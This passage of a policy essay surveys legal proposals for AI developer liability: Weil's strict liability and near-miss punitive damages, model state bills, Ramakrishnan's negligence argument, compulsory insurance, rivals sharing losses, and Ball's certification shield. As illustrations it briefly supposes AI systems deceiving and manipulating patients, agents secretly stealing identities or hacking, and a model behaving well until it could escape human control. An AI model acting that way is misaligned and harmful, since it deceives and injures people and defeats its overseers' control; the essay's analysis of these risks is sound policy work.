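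LoPucki lists AI, virus laboratories and abandoned oil wells among six technologies that could cause larger disasters, but would apply controller liability to the whole economy. Waitzer (2026) also names AI in *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company's actions*. Waitzer wants Canadian courts to create a narrow exception to limited liability for people who control a company as owners or managers, and considers legislation unlikely because company law reform rarely interests politicians.

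Waitzer's main example is the chemical company DuPont. According to litigation filings, its executives knew by 1984 that a chemical used to make Teflon was toxic, and decided to double production. This is a good argument for suing executives who knowingly cause harm, but a weaker one against limited liability, because DuPont survived and could pay its settlements, and the problem was that polluting remained profitable even after it had paid.

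People in online discussions of AI risk have suggested a more drastic measure, the "unlimited liability company". A legislature would give this status to a particular developer after it had done something terrible, and victims could then claim the personal wealth of its executives and perhaps its shareholders. The idea is mainly a warning to executives that company law may not protect them if the public becomes angry enough. In the United States it would probably be unconstitutional, because legislatures may not single out people for punishment without a trial. A statute that applied to every developer, and only to future conduct, would be much more likely to survive a court challenge. Executives would also know what they stood to lose while they could still prevent the harm.

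## The case for stricter liability of the company itself

Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor who thinks nobody may be liable for some of the harm AI agents cause, wants to increase developers' own liability while letting shareholders keep their limited liability. Developers would have to pay for harm caused by their most advanced models even if they had been careful. They would sometimes have to pay far more than the cost of the actual harm, when an accident showed that they had risked much greater harm.

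### Why Weil compares AI to dynamite

American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the resulting injuries however careful they were, because these activities are uncommon and stay dangerous even when people take care. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI the same way, because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe.

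Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs somebody over. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers whether they used well-established safety practices, but not whether they should have built such a model at all.

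Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets expects to earn $2 billion from releasing a model. It uses every known safeguard, but the model still has a 5 per cent chance of causing $60 billion of harm. The expected harm is $3 billion, so if nobody else benefits, the release is bad for society. A court that considered only the safeguards would not hold the developer liable, so the developer would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $3 billion in damages, and would do better to wait until new safety methods had reduced the risk.

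Strict liability also means the government doesn't have to specify the right safety measures in advance. Weil considers this its main advantage, because the companies have most of the expertise. Weil adds that liability works even though experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. This is only partly true, because a developer that put the risk at 0.05 per cent instead of 5 per cent would expect to pay only $30 million, and would release the model.

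The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts would find it hard to impose strict liability on AI companies without a statute. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, strictly liable for what their customers do. Under the American Law Institute's most recent guidance, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, and dangerous AI capabilities may soon be common. A legislature could override both rules.

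### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

Strict liability achieves much less when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss to punish or deter. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a catastrophe, Weil would use these damages to make the developer pay for that risk.

Weil's example is an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the system has also deceived people in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do something much worse.

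To calculate the extra damages, let *p* be the chance of a loss too large for the developer to pay, *L* the size of that loss, and *n* the number of smaller, payable incidents that the developer should expect. The developer then pays extra damages of *pL/n* for each payable incident. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss is $10 billion. If the developer should also expect ten payable incidents, it pays an extra $1 billion for each.

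Without the extra damages, a developer with $100 billion in assets would treat the 1 per cent chance as costing it $1 billion, a tenth of the real figure. (Strictly, a court should leave out the $100 billion that victims could collect after the catastrophe itself, which would reduce the extra damages to $900 million per incident.)

Courts would need to decide which losses are too large to pay for. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that existing insurance policies seemed to cover at most about $10 billion. He would set the threshold for such losses low at first and let developers raise it by proving that they had more insurance.

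Weil would also put more of the extra damages on incidents whose prevention would make the catastrophe less likely. The drug trial qualifies, because fixing the model's tendency to deceive would also reduce the larger risk. Preventing a simple arithmetic mistake in a patient's dose might not. Without this distinction, a developer could save money by training its model to avoid embarrassing incidents while leaving the underlying flaw alone.

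#### Constitutional limits

Current American law would block many of these awards. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful. A court could not easily add $1 billion in punitive damages for an incident that did $20 million of harm, because that is 50 times as much, but it might if the harm were $200 million, because the award would then be only five times as much.

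The court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, which is hard to reconcile with charging it for a risk to millions of strangers. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more helpful to Weil. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did.

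Weil acknowledged in the interview that judges would have to enforce these limits. A legislature might do better to collect the extra money as a charge paid to the state. That would also avoid giving $1 billion to someone with a minor injury, although the Constitution forbids excessive fines too.

#### Can juries estimate tiny probabilities?

Weil expects each side to call experts, as they already do for other damages that are hard to quantify. The jury would decide how large a risk the developer should have seen when it released the model. To those who doubt juries can do this, Weil replies that they need only be roughly right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

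This is a reasonable answer for moderate risks, but not for very small ones. Weil gives the example of a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second to $80 billion. Nearly all of the damages therefore depend on the chance of extinction, which experts disagree about most. A jury that put it at 1 in 100 million would reduce the $80 billion to $800 million, and nobody could ever check which estimate was right.

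#### Catastrophes without earlier incidents

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the scheme fails if a catastrophe comes without warning. If a model behaved well until it could escape human control, courts would have nothing to punish before the catastrophe.

Even if incidents occur, there may be too few of them. The $1 billion figure assumes 1,000 payable incidents for every catastrophe. With only ten per catastrophe, a developer would have to pay $100 billion for each. Weil estimates that 1,000 incidents per catastrophe would let courts deal with harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, but this works only if each developer seldom has an incident. A developer with $100 billion could pay that much only once. If such incidents turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval for models, as is done for medicines.

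Liability rules cannot address some problems, as Weil also accepts. If AI-generated misinformation distorts an election, usually nobody can sue. Nobody can sue a developer either for publishing research that helps its rivals catch up and so makes everyone rush. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, where victims would struggle to collect damages.

Weil's scheme would give developers more reason to keep incidents quiet. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability already discourages them from investigating their models' dangers, because their test results can become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot replace regulation, and wants the government or independent experts to check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

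### What the bills would do

Two model bills published in July 2026 would raise developers' liability by statute. They are templates for state legislatures and have no force until a state adopts them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care or that the model acted on its own. If one developer built on another's model, victims could claim the full amount from either. A developer that let others download its model would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

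The deaths need not come from a single event. If a developer's chatbots caused 100 separate suicides within a year, the suicides could count as one catastrophe, but the first victim's family would not know when they sued whether strict liability would apply. Ordinary law would still govern an agent that killed five people and could easily have killed a million. The bill therefore adds strict liability for the largest disasters, which developers are least able to pay for, and has no equivalent of Weil's charge for near misses.

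Passive investors and board members without a managerial role would owe nothing. But the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who controls one "through day-to-day managerial authority" over its models. A founder who personally ran training and releases might therefore be strictly liable, which would be a form of controller liability. A parent company could avoid the definition by staying out of its subsidiary's AI work. American and English law on parent companies has the same weakness.

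The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would cover smaller accidents too. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, much as Germany's new act does. Victims would have to show a defect, and courts would consider how well the developer had tested and secured the model and whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time. Careful work would therefore help a developer defend itself, but following industry practice alone would not be enough.

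Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records, a court could assume that they would have supported the victim's case. Businesses that distributed or used the AI model could also owe the full amount if the model was defective and they helped cause the harm. Neither model bill creates any crimes.

#### Bills about AI agents

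*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) both argue that the law on AI agents still has gaps. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would close one of them. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same act by a person would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The victims would not have to identify a safety measure that the developer missed.

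The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill on hacking by Senators Hawley and Murphy, would create criminal as well as civil liability, Graham reports. Hawley argued for it at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with the White House and much of his party. Supporters at the hearing argued that such liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

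Criminal liability could reach people whom damages do not, because they can still be imprisoned if their company goes bankrupt. But criminal laws usually require intent, and a law on rogue agents with that requirement would seldom apply. Removing the requirement could lead to careful engineers being convicted. Requiring recklessness instead would be a sensible compromise.

Representative Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, is meant to help outsiders sue developers. Trahan released it on 7 October as a discussion draft, Targeted News Service reported, so it was open to comment but not yet introduced in Congress.

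| Proposal | Who could be liable | For what | Kind of liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Frontier developers and those who manage their AI work | Catastrophic harm | Civil, even if they took reasonable care | Model bill for states |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Frontier developers, distributors and business users | Harm from defective models | Civil, if the model was defective | Model bill for states |
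| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking by AI agents | Civil and criminal | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by their AI agents | Civil | Discussion draft |

Many legislators are more concerned with harm to individual users than with catastrophes. Ramakrishnan notes that most of the new state and federal measures respond to harms such as suicides allegedly encouraged by chatbots. New Jersey's bill A5607 is also about chatbots.

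### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan would adapt negligence and keep it as the main rule for AI. Ramakrishnan argues mainly that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, although it receives only part of the benefit.

Suppose a careful developer runs a medical chatbot that provides health benefits worth $5 billion a year but earns the developer only $500 million. The chatbot's unavoidable mistakes cause $1 billion of harm. Society gains $4 billion overall, but strict liability would cost the developer twice what it earns, so it would close the service. Under a negligence rule, the developer would owe nothing and could keep the service running.

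Weil would deal with this by subsidising useful AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a model answers particular questions. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it would train the model to refuse too often, however large its subsidy. A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would be far too complicated to run.

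This is a good objection to strict liability for everything a model does, but a much weaker one to strict liability for catastrophes, because the public loses little when a model refuses to help design a virus. Computer security is a harder case because a model that finds flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing such a model could sometimes do more good than harm.

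#### Misuse by other people

A chatbot might teach someone to program well enough to steal cryptocurrency. Ramakrishnan thinks no sensible court would make the developer pay simply because the chatbot taught well. The developer would probably not be liable under Weil's version of strict liability either, since that version covers only foreseeable harm that comes from what makes the activity abnormally dangerous.

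Ramakrishnan's other example is more of a problem for the catastrophic harm bill. In it, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If such mistakes killed 100 people in a year, the bill could hold the original developer strictly liable but would exempt the university. Victims could still sue the university for negligence, but the developer would be paying for a mistake it had little chance to prevent. A better bill would let developers recover the money from whoever carelessly modified the model.

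#### Proving that the developer was careless

Strict liability spares victims from proving what went wrong inside a company. Ramakrishnan proposes a way to achieve much the same result under negligence law. If a model did something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer that the developer had been careless. Courts might even require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

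Ramakrishnan would also let people claim for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much like a criminal. If an agent broke into a company's computers, for example, the company could claim for lost profits that it might otherwise be unable to recover. With these changes, the main remaining difference from strict liability would be that a developer could still win by persuading the jury it had taken reasonable care.

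That matters most when the developer took every known precaution and the only mistake was releasing the model. Weil argues that a developer cannot be found negligent for that decision. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

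Ramakrishnan seems right about what the law allows. A jury could find the developer in the earlier example negligent because it accepted $3 billion of expected harm to earn $2 billion. But the jury would have to estimate both figures years later, largely from the developer's own records. Under strict liability, the developer has to weigh the two figures before the release, with its own money at stake.

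#### When the disaster would bankrupt the developer

Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, which would save it. Ramakrishnan adds that this gives a company's lawyers a way to argue for safety on purely financial grounds.

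Shavell identified this advantage of negligence, but another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how limited it is. In it, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The table adds what each choice would cost, assuming that courts judge care accurately and the developer considers only expected costs.

| Safety measures | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require advanced measures | Under negligence, if courts require comprehensive measures |
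|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic ones. A negligence rule gives a better result if courts accept the advanced measures as reasonable. If courts demand the comprehensive measures, the developer returns to the basic ones and risks bankruptcy. Even with no safety measures, it would expect to lose only $100 million, so ordinary damages give it no reason to spend $200 million.

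Weil's extra damages could persuade the developer, because it would have to pay for the risk of the full $200 billion disaster before the disaster happened. This would work only if enough smaller incidents came first and courts estimated the risk reasonably well. But the extra damages do not depend on strict liability, so a legislature could accept Ramakrishnan's case for negligence and still adopt them.

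## The case for compulsory insurance and shared funds

A court can award $300 billion against an AI developer, but the victims will not collect all of it unless someone can pay. Supporters of compulsory insurance and shared funds want insurers, other AI developers or the government to provide more money for such awards, while shareholders keep their limited liability. The main model for these proposals is the system Congress created for nuclear power in 1957.

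### How American nuclear operators pay for accidents

In the 1950s many people thought that utilities would not build reactors without a limit on what they could owe after an accident. The Price–Anderson Act set such a limit and in return required utilities to have money ready for victims. After a severe release of radiation, a reactor's owner must also give up most of its legal defences (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025).

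After a nuclear accident, the site owner's insurance pays first. Each nuclear site must have $500 million of cover, which costs about $1.5 million a year on average, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A single pool of insurers sells this cover, and ordinary policies exclude nuclear accidents.

If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the system share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay only after an accident, but they must pay even if their own reactors are on the other side of the country. If that is not enough, they can be charged a further 5 per cent.

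| Source of money | Who pays | Most it provides | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million | $500 million |
| Shared charge | Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million | $16.3 billion |
| Anything further | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount | – |

The nuclear industry's liability for an accident stops at about $16.3 billion. Congress has committed itself to consider further help, but the act does not say where the money would come from. Victims might also have to wait, because the act limits the shared charge to $24.7 million per reactor each year to protect the other owners' finances. Collecting all of it would take more than six years.

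The system worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurance adjusters immediately gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But no accident has exhausted a site's own insurance, so nobody knows how well the shared charge would work. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

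Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. They are right about an accident on the scale of Fukushima. But under the act, the victims of a $10 billion accident would be paid in full, while an uninsured utility with $2 billion in assets would leave most of their losses unpaid.

### A capped version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, or by the kind of threat, such as a biological weapon. Victims could claim only against the developer, up to a cap, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

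In practice, a company's liability is already limited to what it can pay, so a legal cap above that amount can increase what victims collect if the developer must insure up to the cap. Suppose a developer with $5 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. Under ordinary strict liability, victims would collect $5 billion if that harm occurred, and the developer's expected loss would be $5 million a year. With a $20 billion cap and insurance for the full amount, victims would collect $20 billion, and a fair premium would be $20 million a year. If the insurer noticed a safety measure that halved the risk, the measure would save the developer $10 million a year in premiums, instead of the $2.5 million in expected losses it would save without insurance.

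The same cap would be a mistake for a developer with $200 billion, which could pay for the whole $50 billion accident. A $20 billion cap would leave victims with $30 billion in uncompensated losses. The cap therefore has to be higher than the richest developer's assets or vary by developer. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers would cover a single company for at most about $20 billion, so they could not provide enough coverage for a much higher cap on their own.

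Investors could add a little to the money available for compensation. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, which already help pay for damage from hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and earn a high return, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could attract between $350 million and $500 million, about as much as the insurance for one nuclear site.

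If the developer were the only possible defendant, insurers would know which policy had to pay, and victims would not have to work out which of several companies was at fault. Trout also argues that the businesses using a model have less influence over its behaviour as it becomes more autonomous. But victims would lose the right to sue a wealthy company that had used the model carelessly. In the German example of a defective model built into cars, they could no longer claim from the carmaker, which was the only company able to pay them in full.

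Trout gives another reason for making insurance compulsory. The leading developers may be those that most underestimate AI's dangers, since a company that took the dangers more seriously would probably have moved more slowly. A premium set by somebody else would correct some of this optimism.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's advisers on frontier AI that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

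### Government as insurer of last resort

No private insurer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government take on this risk and charge developers for it in advance. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. If a run had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion.

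Developers would pay the fee before anything went wrong, so it could make them more careful even if the first serious accident was the catastrophe itself. Weil's punitive damages work only if a smaller accident comes first. If a disaster left no survivors, there would be nobody to compensate, and the fee would serve only as a tax on risk.

#### How experts would set the fee

Officials would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely it was. These experts would include developers, who know the most about their models but also have the most to gain from playing down the danger.

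Trout would reward honest answers through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what everyone else will say. They earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group expects 20 per cent of respondents to put the risk of a disaster above 1 per cent, and 40 per cent do, those 40 per cent earn a bonus.

The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is high will expect more people to give that answer than the rest of the group expects, so giving it is their best chance of a bonus. This holds only if they believe most other people are answering honestly too.

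A developer might still lie if a lower fee were worth more than the bonus. Trout therefore proposes ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, including many more independent experts than developers, and fining companies that coordinate their answers.

These precautions might produce honest estimates, but the estimates could still be wrong. Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check their estimates against. The fee could be ten times too high or too low for years before anyone found out. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

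The fee also has a flaw similar to one Trout criticises in the payments nuclear operators once made to the government for a guarantee against large claims. Those payments depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could not reduce them by running the reactor more safely. Trout's fee would depend on computing power, so a developer that made its model safer might not pay less until experts lowered their estimates for every model of that size. To avoid this, the survey would need to collect estimates for individual developers.

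In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the federal government require insurers to price severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would be easier to start than a new survey, and officials could compare the insurers' estimates with the survey's.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, with more public money going to projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula for this kind of funding, if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing, because a project that interests only one company is less likely to help the others.

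### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. American states have similar arrangements for insurance companies, called guaranty associations. When an insurer fails, its competitors contribute to a fund that pays its customers' claims, up to a limit.

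Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose developer A has $100 billion and causes $300 billion of harm. A pays everything it has, and its four rivals owe the remaining $200 billion.

| Rival | Share of the risk | Amount owed | Assets | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | $80 billion | $500 billion | $80 billion |
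| C | 30% | $60 billion | $200 billion | $60 billion |
| D | 20% | $40 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion |
| E | 10% | $20 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Victims receive $285 billion, compared with $100 billion under existing law. Friedman explains in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that if A had insurance, its rivals would owe less, because the insurer would pay before they did.

#### Would rivals watch one another?

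A would lose the same $100 billion with or without this rule, so any improvement in its safety has to come from its rivals.

Suppose A has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the disaster and could halve it for $600 million a year. A would save only $500 million in expected damages, so it would not buy the measure on its own. But B would save $400 million, because it would owe $80 billion after a disaster. B could give A $150 million towards the measure, and both companies would expect to save more than they spent.

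Free-riding becomes a problem when the measure is more expensive. If it cost $1.2 billion, A would need at least $700 million from its rivals, which is more than B alone would save. B, C and D could afford that together, but each would prefer to let the others pay, so they might never agree, even though the measure would save society $1.5 billion a year.

Friedman expects developers to respond with safety agreements and outside audits. They might also share tools for detecting and restraining dangerous behaviour in AI models. At present a developer gains little by giving such a tool to its competitors, but under shared liability doing so would reduce what it might have to pay. Developers could also set up a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

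Watching a rival is harder than paying for a known safety measure. B cannot inspect A's unreleased models without A's permission, and A has secrets to protect. The nuclear industry solved this with its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout recounts that the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by showing its board and the government regulator warnings that the utility had ignored. The precedent is encouraging, but nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate regions when the institute began. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so they would be more reluctant to let each other's inspectors in.

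#### Collusion

Competing companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to raise prices or delay a new competitor. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements are probably already lawful, but would add an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt. Congress would have to write the exemption narrowly to avoid protecting collusion.

Shared liability could also give rivals a reason to hide one another's accidents. If B discovered that A's model had caused the disaster, telling the public could cost B $80 billion. B might also help A fight the victims in court, or lobby for weaker liability laws. Any antitrust exemption should therefore require developers to tell a regulator what they learn about each other.

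#### New entrants and failures

E would go bankrupt because of a disaster it had nothing to do with. Investors would hesitate to fund a new developer that another company's mistake could bankrupt, so the rule might protect the large developers from competition.

The Price–Anderson Act avoids this problem by exempting reactors below 100 megawatts from the shared charge. An AI statute could similarly exempt small developers. But if an exempt developer caused a catastrophe, either its victims would get nothing from the fund or the larger developers would have to pay for a company that had never shared the risk. The same would be true of foreign developers outside the scheme.

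The fund would be weakest after a disaster that hurt the whole industry. E's failure already leaves $15 billion unpaid. An AI disaster would probably also drive down the share prices of other AI companies, as AI Frontiers points out in its discussion of bonds. If C's assets fell from $200 billion to $50 billion, C would also fail and leave another $10 billion unpaid. Limited liability would still protect C's shareholders from owing any of it. Letting developers pay over several years, as nuclear operators can, would keep more of them in business but delay compensation.

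Friedman also considers making rivals pay before A runs out of money, in case A is close to an important safety breakthrough and its collapse would leave its technology to a less careful owner. A would then have less to lose from an accident. Friedman suggests making A repay its rivals over time, which would reduce this problem if A survived. But almost any developer facing bankruptcy could claim that safety depends on its survival.

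### When insurers make companies safer

Lower premiums for safer companies would encourage care, but insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard.

Insurers can push customers to reduce risk by charging risky ones more, inspecting them, refusing to cover them or making them pay the first part of any loss. They sometimes pay for safety research too. American fire insurers backed a laboratory in 1894 to test electrical equipment, because they had to pay when buildings burned down, and car insurers now fund crash tests.

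In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) uses these examples to argue that insurers would judge AI developers better than paid auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient because the companies they rated could choose a different agency. Insurers would have more reason to be careful, because they would have to pay the claims if they approved a dangerous developer.

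This is a good argument for the insurer's incentives, but insurers also compete for customers. Critics such as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors whose work Trout discusses, point to insurers that charged too little to win business. Some insurers encouraged customers to hide information or tick boxes to avoid liability.

Government support can also weaken insurers' incentives. The United States shares the cost of large terrorist attacks with insurers but charges them essentially flat rates. Trout cites evidence that this arrangement created more moral hazard among insurers than similar schemes did in other rich countries.

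#### Which kind of insurance would work for AI

Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. They have less to add when a product mainly endangers its buyers, because customers already prefer safer products. If a chatbot keeps making mistakes, its developer loses business. Insurers can do more about rare disasters that hurt outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and attacks a bank, because preventing them wins a developer few customers.

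The number of insurers also matters. If ten insurers compete, one that pays for safety research also helps the other nine, and a developer that dislikes strict inspections can switch. A single insurer covering all the major developers would have neither problem. Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, through one specialised insurer or a mutual. Developers could not meet this requirement by setting up their own insurance subsidiary, because that would put no outsider's money at risk.

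*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, 2026) develops the idea of a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool research. Its members would have a reason to be strict, because they would pay for each other's accidents. But they would also set the rules for themselves and for any newcomer that needed insurance to operate. A government regulator would have to make sure they did not keep competitors out. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the 2025 research.

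Trout's view has changed since the 2024 proposals, which treated developers' inability to pay as the main reason for compulsory insurance. By 2025, Trout thought that competition, overconfidence and the cost of safety research that rivals can copy were bigger problems for the largest companies. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If that is right, a larger fund would compensate more victims without making the leading developers much safer. To make them safer, insurers would have to inspect them and insist on changes.

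Insurers, like developers, have no financial reason to prevent the part of a harm that exceeds what they would have to pay. If a policy pays at most $20 billion, a $20 billion accident and a $1 trillion accident cost the insurer the same amount. Weil accepts this, but expects better security, closer monitoring of AI agents and other precautions against smaller accidents to prevent many larger ones too.

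Insurers would probably offer discounts for measures that stop an accident from starting. They would have no reason to offer one for an emergency system that only stops a $20 billion accident from growing into a $1 trillion one, because the system would save them nothing. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and leave the dangers that do not affect premiums to public regulators.

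## The case for limiting developers' own liability

Some people want safety rules for AI to partly replace lawsuits. They argue that courts are slow and unpredictable, and that developers that meet good safety standards should owe less when their models cause harm. Unlike limited liability, this protection would reduce what even a rich developer has to pay.

### Ball's objections to lawsuits

Dean Ball objects mainly to lawsuits over misuse, in which a customer uses a model to harm somebody else. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. Ball thinks AI developers should be in the same position because people will use AI for almost everything.

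Courts usually limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen. Ball doubts that this rule would exclude much harm when the product is meant to do any intellectual task. In Ball's analogy, humans are still apes, and someone starts selling water from a spring that gives them human intelligence. Ball asks whether the seller should have to pay for everything anyone then does with that intelligence.

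The example exaggerates what negligence law demands, because a seller who took reasonable care would owe nothing. AI developers also have more influence over misuse than a power company does. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they can often monitor how customers use it, which Ball says they should do. Ball also points out that many industries with this protection are heavily regulated, so the comparison supports a shield only alongside strict rules.

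Ball's practical objections are stronger. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards for AI, in whatever order the cases happened to arrive. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. About half of what defendants pay goes to lawyers and other costs rather than to victims.

Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed an American, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if the start-up was to blame. Ball expects negligence to work much like strict liability for developers that let anyone download their models, because a victim could always argue that keeping the model on the developer's own servers would have been safer.

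Ball also fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. This seems unlikely, because tort law is mostly state law. A trial court's decision in one state does not bind courts in other states, and the developer could appeal.

### Certification in return for protection

Ball proposes that a government commission license private organisations to write safety standards for AI developers and check compliance. A developer could choose one of these organisations to audit it every year. If it passed, people harmed by its customers' misuse could no longer sue it in tort. A developer that did not want certification would keep its ordinary liability.

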